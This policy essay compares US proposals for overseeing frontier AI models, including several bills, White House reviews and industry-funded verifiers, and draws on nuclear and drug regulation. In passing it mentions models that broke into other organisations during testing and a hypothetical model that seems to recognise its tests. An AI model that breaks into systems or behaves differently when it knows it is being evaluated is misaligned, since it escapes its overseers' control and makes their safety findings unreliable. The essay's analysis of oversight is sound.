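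Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests using competition to limit caution. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly to AI, and proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers who choose to join. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Developers could switch bodies to escape pointless demands, but they could also do so to escape sensible, expensive ones. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but these would require the government to have enough experts of its own to notice one.

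Deadlines are a simpler guard against excessive caution. A rule that the NRC finished in October 2026 requires it to announce a target date for completing each contested licensing hearing. It expects most hearings to take about a year and the simplest about six months, whereas they often used to take several years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) explains that much of the time saved should come from starting a hearing while the staff are still reviewing the application. This is a good way to save time because nobody has to skip a step, though opponents may have to argue before they have seen the staff's conclusions.

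A deadline becomes dangerous when officials meet it by checking less. Partly to meet the timetable in Trump's order, the NRC in November 2026 narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts that doubted the Detroit breeder reactor in 1956. The committee will now concentrate on safety-significant issues, such as those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" designs, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Its chairman supports the change, and reviewing a familiar design again does waste experts' time. But someone has to decide in advance which issues are important, and few people would have picked the metal plate that came loose in the Detroit reactor.

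Deadlines may tempt regulators to approve drugs too quickly. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data. To reduce that temptation, a law can require officials who miss a deadline to explain why in public, instead of treating their silence as approval.

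Regulators could also publish the harm they expect a delay to cause. Suppose officials want another six-month trial of a drug that has an 80 per cent chance of working and would then save 1,000 lives a year. The delay would lead to 400 deaths on average (0.8 × 500). Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the drug is harmful and would kill 3,000 people before doctors noticed. Even a trial that was sure to reveal this would save only 300 lives on average, so the officials should approve the drug now. Without a published estimate of the deaths from delay, the public would hear only about the 3,000 people the drug might kill.

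However, the 80 per cent estimate will probably come from the company, and the answer depends on it. If the true chance is 50 per cent, the delay leads to only 250 deaths and the trial is worth doing. Officials should therefore publish their assumptions and compare them with what happened a few years later. Companies that habitually exaggerate would then be less likely to be believed.

The last remedy is to set a date for reviewing each rule. Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly, but the saccharin warning stayed on packets for 23 years, until 2000. A review every five years would have made somebody look at the newer evidence sooner.

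Much depends on what happens to a rule if nobody finishes reviewing it. In April 2025 Trump ordered several energy regulators, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to make many of their rules expire unless the agencies renew them. An industry that dislikes a rule then only has to wait for it to expire, and a government can remove protections by understaffing the regulator. It is safer to keep the old rule in force until the regulator publishes a decision, and to let people affected by the rule go to court if the decision is late.

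## Judging the proposed AI oversight bodies

American proposals for overseeing frontier AI differ most in whether a developer may release its model before anyone has reached a decision or must wait for one.

### The proposals in December 2026

For now, the White House oversees AI through voluntary reviews that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026. That month the administration also used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, out of public use. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing" and objects that it lacks explicit authority from Congress and operates "in near-total secrecy". The think tank opposes Trump on most subjects, but it has a point here, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its product will probably treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

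The White House's "SI Force" has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). How much this helps depends on the auditors' contracts. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and an auditor who reports only to the developer cannot warn anyone else. METR could publish its disagreements with Anthropic only because Anthropic had agreed to a review that allowed this.

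Three bills in Congress would replace this arrangement with a law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would have the government license private "independent verification organisations" to check the biggest developers. Trahan revised it in November, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verifiers would test the models, as under the FRONTIER Act.

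The SAFE AI Act is still a draft. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline in November and the text in December. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill's civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models.

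All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which by law must promote American business and exports. The regulator's only duty might be safety, but it would answer to a secretary responsible for both safety and promotion, as the offshore safety bureau did after 2011.

Other proposals are less detailed or have less support:

- Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework in October that relies on federal testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). It is a set of principles for Congress to follow, not a bill.
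- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July that the industry would pay for. The White House has considered the idea.
- Senator Bernie Sanders wants a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and a permanent ban on superintelligence, as Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported.
- In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department before any powerful model goes on sale (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

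Any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

### The same questions for each proposal

The table leaves out Cantwell's framework because its principles don't settle most of these questions. Several answers for the FRONTIER Act come from its July text. The column for an industry-funded body shows what its founders would have to decide.

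| Question | White House arrangement | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Industry-funded body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom else does it serve? | A president who promotes AI | A department that promotes business | A department that promotes business | A department that promotes business | The developers that pay for it |
| Who picks or pays the testers? | Developers hire auditors; the White House directs government testers | An official whom the Commerce Secretary appoints licenses private verifiers | Private verifiers test, under a Commerce regulator | The government uses its own evaluators | Developers pay; the founders must decide who picks the board |
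| Is access to models guaranteed? | No, though the White House can apply pressure | Yes, at the largest developers | In effect, because release needs approval | Yes, evaluators work inside the companies | Only if the law makes membership compulsory |
| Are findings and dissent published? | Seldom | Developers publish their safety frameworks, with redactions | Schiff has called for monitors who report risks | Sponsors promise incident reports and more transparency | Only if its charter or the law requires it |
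| What happens if tests are inconclusive? | Release, unless the White House objects | Release, unless the government acts | No release without approval | It depends how the safety standard is worded | Release, unless members have agreed to wait |
| Who can overrule it? | The President | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary | Its members, or a public supervisor if it has one |

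The row on publication is the least reassuring, because "transparency" can mean that a company publishes its safety framework while testers' objections to its model stay private. During the BSE crisis, British ministers published the Southwood report in full and still misled people about it, so a law should specify which documents the regulator must publish, including signed dissents.

The last row shows that the three bills would change little for top officials. Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary could block a model but would not have to. If evaluators reported a danger and the secretary did nothing, the model could go on sale without anyone explaining why. Congress could fix this by requiring the secretary to answer each warning in writing, as the Transportation Secretary must answer accident investigators.

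The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gave the secretary even more control by letting the secretary appoint the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the whole system. The President chooses every other under secretary in the department, with the Senate's consent. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this was a drafting accident. An earlier draft had given the work to the director of the government's testing centre, whom the secretary appoints, and the new version changed the title but kept the method of appointment. Either way, senators would have had no chance to question the country's most important AI regulator before the appointment.

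### A model whose tests settle nothing

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March. In tests, it has sometimes broken into a well-defended practice network, but only after the testers gave it hints. It also seems to recognise some of the tests. When the review period ends, nobody knows whether criminals could use it to shut down a power grid.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions against such a risk are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk", taking into account how likely and how large each is. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. This rule is a legal version of the *C*/*H* threshold, with *C* being the benefits lost through caution.

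If the model would bring benefits of $2 billion over the next year and an attack on the grid would cost $100 billion, the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the probability of an attack is below 2 per cent. But if the experts' estimates range from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the rule gives no answer, and the result depends on who has the burden of proof.

The rule also compares releasing the model only with never releasing it, although the regulator could ask for more time. Suppose three more months of testing would show whether the model was dangerous. Waiting would cost a quarter of the year's benefits, or $0.5 billion, but would be better if the probability of an attack was above about 0.5 per cent. At 1 per cent, the model passes the bill's test, and releasing it immediately would be worth $1 billion on average (the $2 billion of benefits minus 1 per cent of $100 billion). Waiting would be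 worth almost $1.5 billion. If the extra tests had only an even chance of detecting the danger, the threshold for waiting would rise to about 1 per cent.

For much of the range of the experts' estimates, a short delay is better than immediate release or a ban. The proposals vary in how easily they would produce such a delay.

Under the White House arrangement, the auditor tells the developer that the tests were inconclusive. The developer may release the model on 1 March unless someone in the White House objects, in which case the administration can use export controls. No published rule sets how much doubt would justify using them. The same test results could therefore lead to a release in one month and a forced withdrawal in another, depending on who was paying attention and how well the company was getting on with the administration.

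Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would assess a developer's safety framework and precautions, and could recommend improvements. If the verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the July bill. But if the verifier couldn't tell whether the model was dangerous, the attorney general would have a weak case and the model would probably be released.

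The July text gives verifiers a good reason to record their doubts. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved lacked adequate precautions, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. In this example, a sensible verifier would write down that the tests were inconclusive and recommend close monitoring of the model's early users. That would leave the kind of record missing from the AEC's deliberations, though verifiers might also protect themselves by listing every precaution they could think of.

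Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay unreleased until the regulator approved it, so the developer would have a strong reason to produce better evidence quickly. Of the three bills, this one sets the clearest default but is also the most prone to the excessive caution that critics see in the FDA. To guard against this, the regulator should have to decide within a fixed time and, if it refuses, say which further test could change the decision.

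Under the SAFE AI Act, whether this model passed would depend on how the government worded its standard. The model would fail if developers had to show that their models could not carry out such an attack. It would pass if the standard prohibited only models that evaluators had shown to be capable of one, and the Commerce Secretary would then have to decide whether it seemed dangerous enough to block.

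One practical advantage of the draft is that government evaluators would already be inside the company, so they could start the extra tests the next day without negotiating for access. They would also test models before the company used them internally, which matters because the models that broke into other organisations in the summer of 2026 were still in testing.

But most of the draft's provisions would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028. Until then, the secretary could issue emergency orders, and everything else would continue by default. Hashim and his co-authors consider the draft the strongest of the three bills but call this delay its biggest problem.

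**An industry-funded body.** The developer's competitors would help fund the body that judged its model, and might sit on that body's board. They might want to delay a rival's product, or they might be lenient because their own models would be judged next. Either way, the decision would depend on more than the test results. An AI body would need safeguards like FINRA's before people could put much trust in its verdict on this model.

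### Who should do the work

People who want to gather expertise in Commerce have a good practical argument. The government's testing centre is already there, and few officials elsewhere in government have comparable experience. A new agency would spend its first year or two hiring, probably from the centre.

The work may also be less daunting than it sounds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors. If each lab released six important models a year, and each review took four person-months, as the outside review of DeepMind's safety case did, ten full-time reviewers could handle all 30. Running the tests would take many more people and a lot of computing power,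 but the office would still be small by federal standards.

The institute warns, however, that a requirement to pass a review before release has force only "in proportion to" the testing centre's capacity. If five people had to do the work of ten, the effect would depend on whether models could go on sale without a decision. The MONITOR Act would not allow this, so a queue of safe models would build up and developers would demand that the government relax the rules. If it were allowed, half of the models might go on sale unexamined.

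The objection to Commerce itself remains, because a reviewer there could find an American model dangerous in the same week that the secretary was abroad promoting it.

An independent agency would avoid this conflict, but none of the three main bills would create one. Sanders's proposal comes closest, although a cabinet department isn't independent of the President, who can dismiss its secretary at any time. The new department wouldn't have Commerce's duty to promote business in general, but a department that deals with only one industry can become that industry's advocate, as the Department of Agriculture did with farming. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put oversight in the Energy Department, which has excellent laboratories but is an odd choice for anyone worried about dual mandates, because it has been both promoting nuclear power and authorising reactors.

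A commission with fixed terms and its own budget would be better protected than either, though President Trump's dismissal of a nuclear commissioner in 2025 shows the limits of that protection. The main argument against a commission is the time it would take to create. If Congress decides it cannot wait, it could start the regulator in the Commerce Department and set a date for moving it out. Until then, the regulator could have a Senate-confirmed head with a fixed term and the right to publish without the secretary's permission.

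Supporters of private regulators argue that nobody, including the government, knows how to test whether AI models are safe yet. The Washington Examiner article argues against Congress simply funding the government's testers "because the tests don't exist yet." Researchers can learn a lot by probing a model, but they cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. Several competing verifiers might find better methods sooner than one agency would. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, as wanting "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes."

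Competition would probably produce more methods, but accountability is a problem because catastrophes are too rare to reveal which verifiers are careless. Suppose a lax verifier approves models that together have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. It has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99¹⁰). Throughout, it could truthfully advertise a perfect record while being cheaper and quicker than its stricter competitors. The July text includes rules on conflicts of interest, disclosure of verifiers' funding and panels of experts to advise on licences, all meant to keep verifiers honest. The regulator would also have to re-test a random sample of approved models itself, which would require skilled testers.

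The last group would create no new body. Some, like Trump in September, would leave AI roughly as it is. Others would rely on the courts. The argument for this is stronger than it may seem, because a developer that has to pay for the damage its model does has a reason to be careful even if no official predicts the right danger. The SAFE AI Act would pair its regulator with liability for developers when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

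Liability works well for harms a company can afford but badly for the largest ones, because a developer worth $1 billion loses no more from a $100 billion accident than from a $1 billion one. Victims would also have to show what the model did, and the developer would hold most of the records. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability could help enforce the other rules, but notes that somebody still has to turn the principle into a workable standard.

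A new law can also do less than the present arrangement. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. This can happen when a statute replaces broad, improvised powers with narrow ones. Comparing a bill with existing powers is a more useful test than asking about Anthropic's motives, and it applies equally to bills from people with nothing to gain.

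In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for, as a minimum, binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluations and freedom for states to go further. The SAFE AI Act seems to meet all three demands, but the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

### How AI differs from the older cases

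Regulators have to work much faster with AI. The company that built the breeder reactor near Detroit waited almost ten years between its application and its high-power licence, and AI developers could release and replace several generations of models in that time. Congress has shown that it can move quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, notes that the FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to a bill in seven weeks. But a law that Congress writes quickly can also go out of date quickly, and the July text contains an example.

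The proposed regulator would cover models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, which protects small developers from having the regulator extend its reach to them. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, then in three years a model as capable as one at the threshold today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the threshold. The regulator would have no power over that model unless Congress passed another law.

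In the July text, outside verification applies only to developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years. A developer that had spent $9 billion would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to check that it followed the framework, but no licensed verifier would assess whether its precautions were good enough. Sparing smaller companies a heavy cost is a reasonable aim, but there is little reason to assume that a developer's models are safer because it spent $9 billion rather than $10 billion.

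AI companies also hold most of the expertise. The AEC's safety staff could consult the agency's own laboratories, which had the most expertise on reactors, but an AI regulator has to ask the developers. Schiff has praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside the companies (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*), and the SAFE AI Act would do this with government staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every reactor site since Three Mile Island, so the idea is not new or especially radical. The main danger is that evaluators will come to share their hosts' views, as inspectors did at the offshore regulator's office in Lake Charles. Moving them between companies every year or two would help, and would also let them spread good safety methods among developers if trade secret rules allowed it.

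Secrecy was a problem with nuclear weapons and reactors too, but AI adds commercial secrets to military ones. Some of this secrecy is legitimate. The July version of the FRONTIER Act provides for standards that developers must meet when justifying redactions, and it would let state attorneys general opt in to receive certain confidential reports. The second provision may be more valuable, because if the White House ignored a warning, an attorney general in California or Texas would have seen it too and could go to court.

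Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation, a gap that would have been easy to close. An AI regulator would need such reports even more than Japan's nuclear authority did at Hamaoka, because it would know less about the industry it oversees.

Finally, there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is dangerous. Older technologies raised similar problems, though physicists in the 1950s could at least measure a dose of radiation, even if they disputed what it did to people. In 1971 the AEC was unsure how to judge emergency cooling. Its experts could still have said beforehand which test results would make them restrict a reactor's power, which would have put them in a much stronger position when the unwelcome results arrived.

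AI evaluators could do the same for the model in the example. Before testing, they and the developer would write down how many break-ins without hints would count as a failure, how many clean attempts would count as a pass, and what the developer could do with the model if the result fell in between. For instance, the developer might offer the model for three months to companies that defend power grids, which could use it to find weaknesses while the evaluators finished their work.
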